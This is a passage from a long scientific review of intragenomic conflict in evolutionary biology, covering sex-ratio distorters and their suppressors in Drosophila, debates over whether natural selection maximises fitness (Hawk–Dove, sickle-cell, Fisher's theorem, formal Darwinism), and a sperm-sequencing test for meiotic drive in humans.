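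Even when these averages are low, a trait can be strongly distorted for long periods. In one of Scott and West's illustrations, the genome has a million loci, and each has a one in 100 billion chance per generation of producing a distorter or a suppressor. With *θ* at 0.04, a new distorter would appear every 2.5 million generations and act unopposed for about 104,000 generations. An average of 0.025 therefore describes a trait that is shifted by 0.6 about 4% of the time and not at all otherwise. A biologist who surveyed many such traits would find most of them at the individual's optimum and a few far from it.

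The average is also sensitive to the rates at which mutation produces distorters and suppressors, which nobody has measured in general. If a given locus were ten times less likely to produce a suppressor than a distorter, the average in the worked example would rise to 0.25.

When cabals are large, new distorters often arise before suppressors have removed the old ones. Scott and West simulated this in populations of 2,000 individuals. Larger genomes had more distortion when each distorter needed its own suppressor and did little harm in the presence of a stronger distorter. They had less distortion when any suppressor worked partly against every distorter and surplus distorters harmed the body. These details hardly mattered when cabals were small, as they usually are in nature. Scott and West conclude that little distortion is the most common outcome, but they do not claim that large distortions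 never evolve.

### *Dox* and the suppressor that came from it

The X-linked distorter *Dox*, which disables Y-bearing sperm in *Drosophila simulans*, shows how suppression can arise. In *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007) traced the suppression of *Dox* to a small region of chromosome 3 and named the gene responsible *not much yang*, or *Nmy*. Males with two broken copies of *Nmy* produced up to 93% daughters when raised at 18 °C, but only about 60% at 25 °C.

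*Nmy* began as an RNA copy of *Dox* that was converted back into DNA and inserted into chromosome 3. A later duplication placed a reversed copy of part of this sequence near the original. RNA made from the two copies folds into a hairpin. The cell cuts the hairpin into short pieces that match the RNA of *Dox* and lead to its destruction. The broken version of *Nmy* has lost one of the two copies, so its RNA cannot form the hairpin.

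Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007) identified *Dox* itself in a companion paper, *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*. Males that lacked both a working *Dox* and a working *Nmy* had offspring with a normal sex ratio. A male therefore needs *Nmy* to produce a normal sex ratio only if he carries the distorter, *Dox*.

This is close to what Leigh's argument predicts. The suppressor is on an autosome, does not share the distorter's gains, and works through machinery that fly cells already had. It also evolved from the distorter's DNA. Presgraves and colleagues describe similar cases in other species. In maize, damaged copies of one of Ab10's motor-protein genes produce small RNAs that may silence the working copies. In fission yeast, some *wtf* genes that once encoded a poison and an antidote now encode only the antidote, so they protect spores without killing others.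 Effective suppressors may therefore arise more easily than if each had to evolve from unrelated DNA.

But suppression has not ended this conflict. *Dox* belongs to a gene family, and Presgraves and colleagues report about 18 inserted copies across *D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, a group roughly 250,000 years old. Each species also has two hairpin genes, which probably silence different members of the family. In *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, deleting *Nmy* from one strain of *D. simulans* reduced the number of sons, and deleting the other hairpin gene, *Tmy*, made males sterile. Natural X chromosomes that lack certain *Dox*-family genes reversed both effects. Suppression can thus keep the sex ratio near the individual's optimum, but male fertility then depends on the suppressors continuing to work.

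### Distorters that reappear in crosses

Suppression hides a distorter from anyone who studies only one population. Suppose one population has both a distorter and its suppressor, and a second has neither. First-generation hybrids inherit the suppressor, but when these hybrids breed, some of their offspring inherit the distorter without the suppressor, and the distortion returns. Scott and West cite crosses between *Drosophila* species that produced large deviations in the sex ratio in this way.

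Geneticists discovered two of the three known sex-ratio systems in *D. simulans* by crossing it with other species. *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis* explains that they were using these crosses to study why hybrid males are sterile. In one case, they put segments of a related species' chromosome 3 into *D. simulans*, which removed its copy of *Tmy*.

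The *Dox* system first appeared in inbred lines descended from a cross between *D. simulans* and *D. sechellia*. Tao and colleagues found that the broken copy of the suppressor came from *D. simulans*, not from *D. sechellia* as geneticists had first thought. In the *D. simulans* parent strain, 6.1% of chromosomes still carried the broken copy. If flies in that strain mated at random, about 0.4% of males would have two broken copies and could produce too many daughters.

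*Dox* also varies within the species, since some natural X chromosomes have lost it. Scott and West's models predict that once suppression has evolved, one of the two loci will have almost no variation, so mating within a population will not bring the distortion back. *Dox* and *Nmy* do not quite fit this prediction. Still, if so few males lack a working suppressor, the population's sex ratio would hardly change.

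Drive that reappears in a cross does not always prove that it had been suppressed. An autosomal driver that has reached fixation will drive again in a cross with a population that never had it, even if no suppressor ever existed. An X-linked sex-ratio distorter gives better evidence, because an unsuppressed one would leave a visible excess of daughters in the population.

More direct evidence comes from watching suppression evolve. Scott and West cite experiments on two *Drosophila* species in which introducing a driving X led to the evolution of suppression. In natural populations of *D. simulans*, stronger distorters tend to occur alongside stronger suppression, and one driving X has become rarer where suppression is complete. Studies of another kind of sex-ratio distorter have found that a suppressor can spread from rarity to fixation in about five generations. Geneticists have found suppressors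 on both the autosomes and the Y in most species with a driving X.

### Defining the organism's objective by the majority

Fromhage and Jennions use Leigh's idea to define what an organism should maximise. They call the interest shared by most of an organism's genes the "majority interest". They measure it with an imaginary "reference gene" that is present in the organism, rare in the population, inherited fairly and almost never expressed.

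The reference gene is rare, so strangers are unlikely to have it, and a biologist can count its copies through family relationships. It is inherited fairly, so it gains nothing from drive. It is almost never expressed, so it cannot direct help to its own copies as a green-beard gene does. The reference gene therefore leaves the most copies when the body does whatever best propagates most of the other genes.

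In an outbred species with two copies of each gene, the number of reference-gene copies that arise because an individual exists is half of

its own offspring + the sum of *r* × (the change it makes to each relative's offspring).

The bird described earlier had an inclusive fitness of 4.5 by Hamilton's definition. Her total here is 5 + (½ × 3), or 6.5, because the two chicks her sister saved now count. She accounts for 3.25 copies of the reference gene.

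The two definitions rank her options in the same order as long as her sister's help stays the same. If she stopped helping her brother and raised one more chick of her own, her total would fall by half a unit under both definitions, to 6 under one and 4 under the other. Fromhage and Jennions avoid the double counting that Wild and West object to by asking what would change if only this individual behaved differently.

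Their definition gives X-linked genes no weight in a male's objective, because the reference gene follows Mendel's first law. Averaging had left that weight open. When a male can help his mother's offspring by other fathers, the reference gene's relatedness to them is one-quarter, as for an ordinary autosomal gene. Selection on his X-linked genes may favour more help, but under this definition that help would count as a distortion.

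Fromhage and Jennions use "rogue genes" to mean genes that can spread while making the body worse at propagating its other genes. Drivers are one kind and green-beard genes are another. Once a green-beard gene has spread, a mutation elsewhere in the genome that keeps the beard but stops its carrier helping others should also spread, because the carrier still receives help. A third kind can arise when two relatives with the same gene act alike and help is less effective if both give it. A gene for not helping may then spread, although each relative would propagate more of its genes by helping while the other did not. This third kind appears in theoretical models, but Fromhage and Jennions say there is no empirical evidence for it.

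Their proposal identifies a clear objective for the organism if the majority interest prevails. But they postulate that it does, and support this with an argument about the long run. Evidence that a driver is active today cannot refute the claim that selection will eventually neutralise it, unless the claim includes a time limit. Scott and West's models do predict how long distortion should last, but they depend on mutation rates that have not been measured.

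### Sperm killers and missing suppressors

Leigh originally addressed biased meiosis, but Scott and West exclude meiotic drivers such as Segregation Distorter (*SD*) from their conclusions because *SD* does not benefit from changing a trait of the fly.

This is a good reason to exclude *SD* when the question is whether an animal's traits have a single optimum, but it does not show that the animal comes close to its best possible fitness. Scott and West defend using fitness maximisation to work out why a trait evolved. They do not assume that organisms are perfect, since shortages of useful mutations and other constraints can also limit adaptation.

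Some drivers appear to have no suppressors. Presgraves and colleagues give two examples, the *t* haplotype in mice and a driving X called *Sex Ratio* in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Both appear to be ancient, and geneticists have searched extensively for suppressors and found none, though the review cites one possible exception for *t*. The fly example matters more for Scott and West because their models are meant to cover sex-ratio distorters like this one.

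One possible explanation is that these drivers have stalled at intermediate frequencies. In Scott and West's general model, an unsuppressed distorter spreads to every individual, so a suppressor is useful in all of them. A suppressor of *t* or *Sex Ratio* helps only the minority of individuals that carry the driver, so its advantage is smaller. But a smaller advantage should slow a suppressor's spread rather than prevent it, and suppressors of both drivers have had a very long time to evolve. Suppression may reduce fitness in these cases, or the mutations needed for it may be extremely rare. Presgraves and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

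### What counts as a majority

Scott and West measure the majority by counting loci, and they define the individual's interest as whatever most loci favour. *θ* therefore can never exceed one-half, and the majority favours the individual's optimum by definition. The claim that minorities seldom move a trait far from that optimum, however, could turn out to be false.

They also divide the genome separately for each trait. A mitochondrial gene can belong to the cabal for the sex ratio and to the majority for eyesight. If quite different genes formed the majority for each trait, the organism would have a collection of majorities rather than one objective. This is not a serious problem in animals like humans, because most genes are on autosomes, and most autosomal genes share one optimum for each trait.

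Imprinting could remove that majority if it affected every autosomal locus, because half the copies would then be matrigenes and half patrigenes. But well under 1% of mouse genes are known to be imprinted, so the unimprinted loci form a large majority, and selection on them favours the individual's inclusive-fitness optimum.

Counting loci also treats them all as equally able to produce a suppressor. Cosmides and Tooby had warned that having more genes does not guarantee control of a trait. The second model partly addresses this concern, since more loci give a suppressor more places to arise. But the outcome depends on how often suppressors arise, and the number of loci is only a rough guide to that. *Nmy* arose because a copy of *Dox* happened to land on an autosome, and the thousands of other genes in the fly that would have benefited from silencing *Dox* did not have to change.

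## The view that selection has no maximand

Leigh's majority can give an organism a single objective only if selection on the majority maximises something. Many population geneticists doubt that it does, even in a genome with no drivers, imprinted genes or sex chromosomes. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* describes how these geneticists disagree with ecologists, whose textbooks often start by assuming that individuals act as if to maximise their fitness.

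Part of the dispute arises because "maximise" has two meanings, and fitness can be maximised in either sense without being maximised in the other. Population geneticists usually mean that a population's average fitness rises under selection, or is at a peak when gene frequencies stop changing. Ecologists usually mean that each individual has the phenotype, or set of traits, with the highest fitness among those available to it.

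### Hawks and Doves

In the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, an animal's success depends on how common its type is. Animals compete in pairs for a resource worth *v* extra offspring. Two Doves share it and get *v*/2 each, while a Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. Two Hawks fight until one wins the resource and the other loses *c* offspring through injury, so each gets (*v* − *c*)/2 on average.

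In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Grafen (2018) uses a baseline of five offspring, with *v* = 2.5 and *c* = 5. If animals meet at random, these values give the following numbers of offspring.

| Proportion of Hawks | Hawk | Dove | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 10% | 7.125 | 6.125 | 6.225 |
| 30% | 6.375 | 5.875 | 6.025 |
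| 50% | 5.625 | 5.625 | 5.625 |

A lone Hawk among Doves has more offspring than anyone else, so Hawks spread. But both types do worse as Hawks become more common, and the average number of offspring keeps falling until Hawks reach equilibrium at 50% of the population, by which point selection alone has reduced it by 10%.

Average fitness has fallen, yet no animal at the equilibrium could do better by switching strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Grafen (2008), in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, therefore considers examples of falling average fitness irrelevant to what ecologists mean by maximisation. An animal's options are the phenotypes it could have, not the population's gene frequencies.

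This reply preserves individual maximisation only relative to what others are doing. Hawk is the better strategy when Hawks make up less than 50% of the population, and Dove is better when they make up more. Birch describes Gardner and Welch's suggestion that biologists treat the population's current mix of types as part of each individual's environment. The best strategy is then well defined at any moment, though it may change in the next generation.

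Other critics doubt that this is enough. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, compared concepts of fitness maximisation, and Grafen notes that they regard the Hawk–Dove game as a problem case. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, finds it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximises anything closely related to fitness. Selection may not even lead to a Nash equilibrium. Birch cites models in which individual maximisation fails because selection drives a trait to a fitness minimum, a value at which any slightly different mutant would do better. The population then splits into diverging types.

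### A best type that does not breed true

The sickle-cell gene is a counterexample to individual maximisation that does not depend on interactions between individuals. One copy gives some protection from malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose that in a malarial region, people with no copies have 90% as many children as people with one copy, and people with two copies have 20% as many.

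With random mating, the sickle-cell allele's frequency settles at one-ninth. An ordinary copy is paired with another ordinary copy eight times in nine, so its average success is (8/9 × 0.9) + (1/9 × 1), or about 0.91. A sickle-cell copy is also paired with an ordinary copy eight times in nine, so its average success is (8/9 × 1) + (1/9 × 0.2), also about 0.91. Selection no longer favours either allele, although only about 20% of people are born with the fittest combination, one copy of each. About 79% have no sickle-cell copy and 1% have two.

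The fittest type cannot take over because it does not breed true. When both parents have one copy of each allele, only half their children do on average. Birch considers a population in which everyone has this combination. With the numbers above, the population's average fitness would fall from 1 to 0.775 in a single generation, simply because fair meiosis reshuffles the alleles.

At the sickle-cell equilibrium, average fitness is as high as the two alleles allow under random mating, but most individuals do not have the best phenotype. At the Hawk–Dove equilibrium, no individual could do better by changing its behavior, but average fitness is below its maximum. When fitness depends on two loci, selection is not guaranteed to maximize average fitness even if the fitness of each gene combination never changes, because offspring can inherit different combinations from the ones that made their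 parents successful. P. A. P. Moran showed in 1964 that average fitness can decline under these conditions.

The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein answers that populations rarely stay at such points permanently. He compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. A mutation that protected all its carriers from malaria without causing anaemia would displace the sickle-cell gene, and everyone could then have the best phenotype. Birch accepts this possibility but points out that no theorem can establish that the necessary mutations will arise or that the environment will favour the same phenotype for long enough. A species that has recently colonised a new habitat may still be at a temporary stop.

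### What Fisher's theorem says about fitness

Average fitness can fall under natural selection, as the Hawk–Dove game shows. For decades geneticists thought it could not, because of how they read the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate at which fitness increases with the genetic variance in fitness, and a variance cannot be negative.

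In 1972 George Price explained that the theorem concerns only part of the change in average fitness. To isolate it, a geneticist assigns each allele an average effect, which is roughly the difference one extra copy makes to fitness in the current population. These effects come from fitting a straight line to the fitnesses of the genotypes. The geneticist then works out how average fitness would change if allele frequencies moved as selection moves them but the average effects stayed fixed. In a species whose generations do not overlap, the result is

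σ²/*w̄*,

where *w̄* is average fitness and σ² is the additive genetic variance, the part of the variation in fitness that the straight line accounts for.

The Hawk–Dove game shows how this can be positive while average fitness falls. Suppose offspring copy a single parent's strategy and 10% of the population are Hawks. Hawks have one more offspring than Doves, so σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 × 1², or 0.09. Dividing by the average fitness of 6.225 gives an increase of about 0.014. Hawks rise to 11.4% of the population, so every animal meets more of them, and this reduces average fitness by about 0.022. Overall, average fitness therefore falls by about 0.008.

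Grafen argues that only the increase of 0.014 is due to natural selection. Selection has no foresight, so in his view a measure of it should be based on current fitness differences, not on the later consequences of the change. He also shows that the total can mislead, because it depends on how mating combines the alleles. In one of his examples, the theorem's part of the change is 0.0114 whether the organisms mate at random or fertilise themselves, but the total is 0.0074 with random mating and 0.0220 with self-fertilisation.

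Birch replies that selection often changes the average effects of alleles by changing their frequencies, so the theorem leaves out some of what selection causes. This seems right for the Hawk–Dove game, where only selection has acted on the population. Even on Grafen's reading, the theorem measures an improvement over one generation, which later changes can cancel. It does not identify a state of maximum fitness.

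### Formal Darwinism

The most sustained attempt to prove that selection makes organisms act as maximisers is the formal Darwinism project, led by the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen. Grafen connects two pieces of mathematics. The first is an equation published by Price in 1970. When inheritance is fair, it gives the change in the frequency of a gene as

Δ*p* = cov(*w*, *p*)/*w̄*,

where *w* is an individual's reproductive success and *p* is the gene's frequency within that individual. This is the counterpart, for individuals, of Gardner and Welch's covariance formula for genes. The second piece, borrowed from economics, is an optimisation problem. It consists of a set of possible phenotypes and a maximand that assigns a value to each.

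Birch sets out four links that Grafen proved between them:

- If every individual has the best available phenotype, selection changes no gene's frequency and no available alternative would spread.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection changes nothing for the moment, but some alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in the value they achieve, the change in each gene's frequency equals its covariance with that value.
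- If selection has nothing to act on and no available alternative would spread, every individual has the best phenotype.

The proofs assume fair meiosis, no mutation, no selection among eggs or sperm, and a single pattern of inheritance for all the genes considered. They also assume that every individual faces the same options with the same consequences. The 2002 version excluded social behaviour and frequency dependence. In 2006 Grafen extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the maximand, but this requires the effects of different individuals' actions to combine additively. *The inclusive fitness controversy* quotes his statement that the question of how to define inclusive fitness without additivity "has not been settled".

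Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, accept Grafen's proofs but deny that they justify what ecologists assume. The links between selection and optimality hold in the sickle-cell case, even though most individuals there do not have the best phenotype. This is possible because Grafen counts selection as having something to act on whenever individuals differ in fitness. No actual gene has to be changing in frequency, as long as one can imagine a gene whose distribution matches the differences.

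Birch concludes that Grafen's conditions do not identify the points at which populations stop evolving. The sickle-cell equilibrium is stable but does not meet them. A population consisting only of heterozygotes, the fittest genotype, meets them but changes in the next generation. Individual maximisation is therefore not guaranteed when the best phenotype requires two different alleles, or when other interactions between genes prevent it from breeding true.

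Grafen, in *The formal darwinism project in outline*, argues that biologists never took maximisation to mean that a quantity climbs steadily to a peak. He regards cases such as the sickle-cell gene as exceptions. Okasha and Paternotte respond that interactions between genes are common. If these interactions seldom prevent good design, the evidence comes from successful research on animals and not from Grafen's proofs linking selection to maximisation, which would hold even if genetic obstacles were everywhere. This objection is convincing. The proofs clarify what selection would have to achieve for organisms to be maximisers, but whether it usually does so is an empirical question.

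### When social effects do not add up

Inclusive fitness credits each offspring to the individual whose behaviour caused it, which raises a further problem when two individuals cause it together. Suppose two partners can each help the other. Helping reduces the giver's offspring by *c* and increases the partner's by *b*. If both help, each gets a further *d*, as when two hunters together catch more than twice what one would alone. Both partners caused the additional *d* offspring, so it is unclear how much credit each should receive.

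The direction of selection can then depend on how common helping is. Take a species with one copy of each gene, in which a fraction *p* of individuals have a gene for helping. A helper's partner also helps with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-helper's partner helps with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Helpers therefore have more offspring than non-helpers when

*rb* − *c* + *d*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] > 0.

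If *r* is ½, *b* and *c* are both 1 and *d* is ¾, the left side is −0.125 when helpers are very rare and 0.25 when almost everyone helps. Selection opposes helping below a frequency of one-third and favours it above that. The simple form of Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, predicts that selection always opposes helping.

Critics including Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson would abandon inclusive fitness for this reason. They would instead build a separate model of gene frequencies for each case, without assuming that individuals maximise anything. *The inclusive fitness controversy* states, as these critics do, that inclusive fitness is a property of an individual only if reproductive success is a sum of separate contributions and the size of each contribution depends only on the genotype of the individual that makes it.

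Okasha and Johannes Martens, and separately Laurent Lehmann and colleagues, analysed games of this kind, in which adding an individual's own offspring to its partner's offspring weighted by relatedness can give the wrong direction of selection. Both groups proposed using an individual's expected number of offspring instead. Levin and Grafen object that this number includes the effects of help from others. The number correctly predicts which genes spread, but an animal cannot choose its partners' genes, so it cannot control the total through its behaviour.

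This objection depends on what counts as a maximand. Wild and West require that the individual control the quantity and that selection favour genes that increase it. Expected offspring number fails the first condition when relatives affect one another. Inclusive fitness meets both conditions when effects are additive, and the remaining dispute is about how badly it fails when they are not.

### The defence of an approximation

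Levin and Grafen concede that inclusive fitness is not well defined in a fully general model. They defend it by arguing that selection near an equilibrium usually acts on small differences in behaviour, for which the problem almost disappears.

In the example above, suppose that everyone helps on a fraction π of occasions and a mutant helps slightly more often. A relative may have the same mutation, but the two will rarely give their extra help on the same occasion. When the mutant gives extra help, its partner therefore nearly always behaves as usual and helps with probability π. The extra help changes the mutant's own offspring by π*d* − *c* and its partner's by *b* + π*d*, so selection favours it if

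*r*(*b* + π*d*) > *c* − π*d*.

This has the form of Hamilton's rule, and the individual's own action causes both effects. With the same numbers as before, selection favours more help when π is above 4/9 and less help when it is below. A population in which everyone always helps is stable, and so is one in which nobody helps. Individuals in either population would appear to maximise inclusive fitness given what the others do, even though the two populations behave in opposite ways. A companion paper, *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, develops the argument formally for individuals that mix behaviours in this way.

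Wild and West instead divide the extra offspring from joint effects equally between the partners and assume weak selection. Their formula predicts which behaviour will be more common in the long run. It does not include the current frequency of helpers, so it cannot predict whether selection will favour them when they are rare.

*Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness*, by Stuart West and Andy Gardner, defends inclusive fitness on practical grounds that Levin and Grafen also adopt. A field biologist can estimate the costs and benefits of a behaviour by counting offspring, without knowing which genes are involved. The alternatives usually require that genetic information. Inclusive fitness also helps biologists decide where to look for unusual behaviour, for example in species where some relatives are much more closely related than others.

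Some evidence suggests that the approximation can hold outside its strict assumptions. *Inclusive-fitness logic of cooperative breeding with benefits of natal philopatry* derived its conclusions by assuming weak selection, and simulations that violated this assumption supported them. However, Levin and Grafen acknowledge that field studies use maximisation as a working hypothesis and can seldom test whether organisms maximise inclusive fitness. A record of successful predictions justifies using the approximation for similar traits but does not establish how often maximisation fails among unstudied traits.

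Recent work has not produced a universal maximand. Wild and West (2026) call inclusive fitness an approximation and leave open whether other maximands are possible. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, a preprint last updated in November 2025, show that the choice of fitness measure can matter even for a trait that need not be social. Their example is bet-hedging, in which organisms give up some average success to reduce risk in bad years. Conclusions about its evolution can depend on whether a model uses a mutant's chance of invading the population or its expected growth rate. Fromhage and Jennions propose a general maximand for organisms but say that it need not increase over evolutionary time.

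### How this differs from intragenomic conflict

None of these failures requires conflict between genes in the same body. When Hawks are rare, every fairly inherited gene in an animal leaves more copies if the animal plays Hawk. Every such gene in a person with sickle-cell anaemia would leave more copies if that person were healthy. The failures instead cast doubt on whether selection maximises any quantity, and in some social interactions it is unclear how to define the quantity at all.

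In intragenomic conflict, the quantity to be maximised can be clear for each gene, as it is for the X-linked and autosomal genes of a father caring for his daughters. That leaves open which genes' inclusive fitness his behaviour should maximise.

Intragenomic conflict and the lack of a maximand are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. Even if suppressors silenced every driver in the human genome, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele would still not breed true. A male's X-linked and autosomal genes could still have different optima if all social effects were additive.

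The arguments for maximisation assume that this kind of conflict is absent. Grafen applies Price's equation only to genes with the same pattern of inheritance, and his version of Fisher's theorem covers one coreplicon at a time. Even a complete proof would leave the X chromosome and the autosomes with separate maximands. Biologists would still need an argument like Leigh's to explain why one of them should count as the organism's maximand.

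## How far conflict displaces real organisms from a single objective

Conflict between an individual's genes may keep its traits away from the values that maximise its inclusive fitness, even where that fitness is well defined. If these deviations are usually small, biologists can go on treating organisms as though they had one objective, and list the exceptions. If they are often large, Haig's picture of the organism as an arbiter among competing interests is more accurate.

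Biologists who know the same facts disagree about how far intragenomic conflict displaces organisms from a single objective. Fromhage and Jennions expect a young animal to demand close to the amount of food that is best for it as an individual. They doubt that imprinted loci influence this trait nearly as strongly as the unimprinted majority does, because imprinted loci are few and pull in opposite directions. They add that imprinting could persist even after its effects on the trait had disappeared. Haig, in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* (2014), objects to Grafen's practice of identifying an individual's interests with those of its largest coreplicon. He argues that imprinting and recombination split the genome into factions, and that there may be no predominant faction in some interactions among kin.

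One reason to expect small displacement is that organisms function well. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, infer from well-functioning genomes and bodies that some processes must resolve or mitigate conflict. *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) gives fair meiosis as an example of such a process, and treats the occasional gene that subverts it as a sign that the genome's unity needs constant maintenance. The inference is reasonable, but it can't be used to measure how much conflict reduces fitness. An animal that lost 5% of its offspring to conflict would still look healthy, and biologists have no conflict-free version of the species to compare it with.

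### Fitness unity and trait unity

Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023), in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, discuss the "paradox of the organism", which is that organisms appear to act as coherent wholes although selfish genetic elements and cancer cells can erode them from within. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, Patten treats individuality as a matter of degree and describes two measures of it. Fitness unity depends on how much harm internal conflict could do to the whole, and trait unity depends on how far the parts differ in their best value for a trait. Patten suggests that conflict may sometimes dissolve an individual altogether, leaving a compromise between competing agents.

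Kennedy and Higginson's model of pregnancy illustrates how far the two can come apart. The calculation below is a rough illustration, not Patten's own formula. It uses the gap between optima to stand for trait unity and the individual's loss of inclusive fitness to stand for fitness unity. If a fetus takes a share *y* of its mother's resources, and her next offspring will have a different father, the fetus's inclusive fitness is

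1 − (1 − *y*)² + ¼(1 − *y*²).

The individual's inclusive fitness is highest, at 1.05, when *y* is 0.80. Patrigenes would do best at a share of 1 and matrigenes at a share of 2/3, so their optima differ by a third of the whole resource. Yet inclusive fitness is 1.00 if the patrigenes get their optimum and about 1.03 if the matrigenes get theirs. This large disagreement over the trait lowers inclusive fitness by only 2 to 5%, because the curve is nearly flat around its peak.

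By contrast, in the version of the model where the share settles at 0.80, the trait is not displaced at all, but the conflict can still reduce the fetus's fitness by almost as much as a complete victory for the patrigenes would.

When the conflict is over the sex ratio, the harm to a male's other genes depends on the rest of the population. A driving X chromosome gains by eliminating his sons, whatever other males are doing. While the population has equal numbers of each sex, a male who fathers only daughters has as many grandchildren as any other male with the same number of offspring, so his other genes lose nothing. Once the population is 80% female, each son leaves four times as many offspring as each daughter, and a male with only daughters has 60% fewer grandchildren than a male with equal numbers of sons and daughters. Biologists therefore could not measure fitness unity once and apply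 the figure to a whole species, because it depends on the population the organism lives in.

### Fisher's geometric model with two optima

Measures of disagreement do not predict where a trait will end up. In 1930 Fisher pictured adaptation as movement through a space in which each trait is a dimension, and the organism and the best combination of traits are points. Mutations are random jumps, and a mutation spreads if it lands closer to the optimum, so the organism approaches the optimum over time.

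Rautiala and Gardner (2023), in *The geometry of evolutionary conflict*, place two optima, *a* and *b*, in the space, one for each of two sets of genes that share control of the body. Each new mutation belongs to side *a* with probability *p* and otherwise to side *b*. It spreads if it brings the organism closer to its own side's optimum, regardless of how it affects the other side. Their example is a genome in which some imprinted loci express the maternal copy and others the paternal copy.

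They define the intensity of conflict as the probability that the next beneficial mutation benefits only one side. This probability is 1 on the line between the two sides' optima, where moving closer to one optimum means moving away from the other. Elsewhere it is lower, because some mutations bring the organism closer to both.

When two sides of a conflict have different optima for a trait, the trait never settles and often leaves the disputed range between them. Suppose the optimum is 0 for side *a* and 1 for side *b*, and the trait is now at 0.6. A mutation on side *a* spreads if it moves the trait anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, and half of that range lies below 0, where a higher value would be better for both sides. If the trait moves to −0.5, a mutation on side *b* can then spread by moving it anywhere up to 2.5. From 2.4, a mutation on side *a* can move it almost as far as −2.4. Each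 step benefits one side but can leave the trait far from both optima. When all mutations are equally likely, the next one to spread is at least as likely to move the trait outside the disputed range as inside it. Rautiala and Gardner call this hyper-maladaptation.

Conflict over one trait can also harm traits for which matrigenes and patrigenes have the same optimum. If they have different optima for growth but the same optimum for kidney shape, a mutation that changes both can spread because of its effect on growth even though it makes the kidneys worse. Rautiala and Gardner call this para-maladaptation. They simulated organisms with one to eight traits, running each case 500 times for 100 successful mutations. The average error per trait stayed about the same regardless of the number of traits, so the total distance from the optimum grew roughly with the square root of that number. Conflict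 over a single trait therefore does more harm to an organism with more traits.

Both sides can lose more through conflict than either would lose if the other won. With equal control and one trait, the organism's average distance from each optimum was more than half the distance between the two optima, so both sides would have done better at the midpoint. With two or more traits, the average distance exceeded the full distance between the optima, so each side would have done better at the other's optimum. Selection does not favour conceding, however, because at any given moment the next mutation on a side still benefits that side.

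Most of this excess depends on mutations that change several traits at once. When Rautiala and Gardner let each mutation affect only one trait, conflict displaced only the disputed trait, and the others reached their optima and stayed there. Real mutations fall somewhere between these extremes.

The most extreme results also depend on large mutations. If no mutation could move a single disputed trait by more than a tenth of the gap between the optima, a trait that began inside the gap could not overshoot either end by more than a twentieth of the gap. Every distance in the model is relative to that gap, so the model can show that conflict may do more harm than the size of the disagreement would suggest, but it gives no estimate for any real animal.

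The balance of control also matters. In the simulations, maladaptation was worst when the two sides produced equal numbers of mutations, and it declined as one side came to dominate. Rautiala and Gardner suggest that matrigenes and patrigenes may often be evenly matched, which could help explain why imprinting disorders are so severe. But most loci are unimprinted, and selection on them favours a third optimum between the other two. Rautiala and Gardner's model has only two sides, and they leave models with more sides to future work. A version with a large unimprinted majority would be a good test of Fromhage and Jennions's claim that such a majority keeps the trait near the individual's optimum.

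### Counting human sperm

Geneticists can test directly for biased inheritance by counting which copy of a gene reaches each sperm. In *A method for low-coverage single-gamete sequence analysis*, Carioscia, Weaver and colleagues (2022) did this for 41,189 sperm from 25 men, with 969 to 3,377 from each man. They used other researchers' sequence data, which covered only about 1% of each sperm's DNA. Each sperm's DNA consists of long stretches from the man's two chromosome sets, so they could reconstruct both sets by comparing his sperm, then infer most of the unread DNA in each one.

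The study tested sites across the 22 autosomes. With so many tests, some sites will look biased by chance, so the study counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 1.78 × 10⁻⁷. Simulations show how large a bias the study could detect at that threshold.

| Sperm from one man | Share of sperm the favoured copy reaches | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,711 (the average) | 57% | 68% |
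| 1,711 | 58% | 91% |
| 950 | 59% | 64% |
| 950 | 60% | 84% |

No site passed the threshold. The strongest signal came from one man's chromosome 2, where one copy appeared in 56.2% of 1,571 sperm. Across the genome, two sperm from the same man had the same copy at 49.9996% of the sites where his copies differed, close to the 50% expected under fair inheritance.

Earlier evidence from families was less clear. Carioscia and colleagues describe a study in which siblings shared slightly more than half their alleles, 50.43%, with no single locus responsible. Other family studies found candidate loci, but the results did not replicate or looked like errors in reading the DNA. Family studies also include only children who survived, so an allele's excess among them could come from deaths before birth rather than from drive. Earlier single-sperm studies used fewer than 500 sperm per man and looked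 only at chosen loci.

The sperm survey is good evidence against strong drive at the loci it covered in these 25 men, but much weaker evidence against slight drive. By the same statistical reasoning, an average sample had only about a one-in-seven chance of revealing a driver that reached 55% of sperm. An 80% chance of detecting one that reached 51% would require about 90,000 sperm from one carrier. The genome-wide average doesn't help much either, because if one copy reaches a share *k* of the sperm, two sperm match with probability *k*² + (1 − *k*)², which is only 50.02% when *k* is 0.51.

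A weak driver that works only in males and reaches 55% of their offspring has an average *t* of 0.05 across the two sexes. Under Scott and West's condition for a driver to spread, it can spread even if it reduces every carrier's number of offspring by up to about 4.8%. The survey could therefore have missed drivers that reduce their carriers' reproduction by several per cent.

### What a survey can miss

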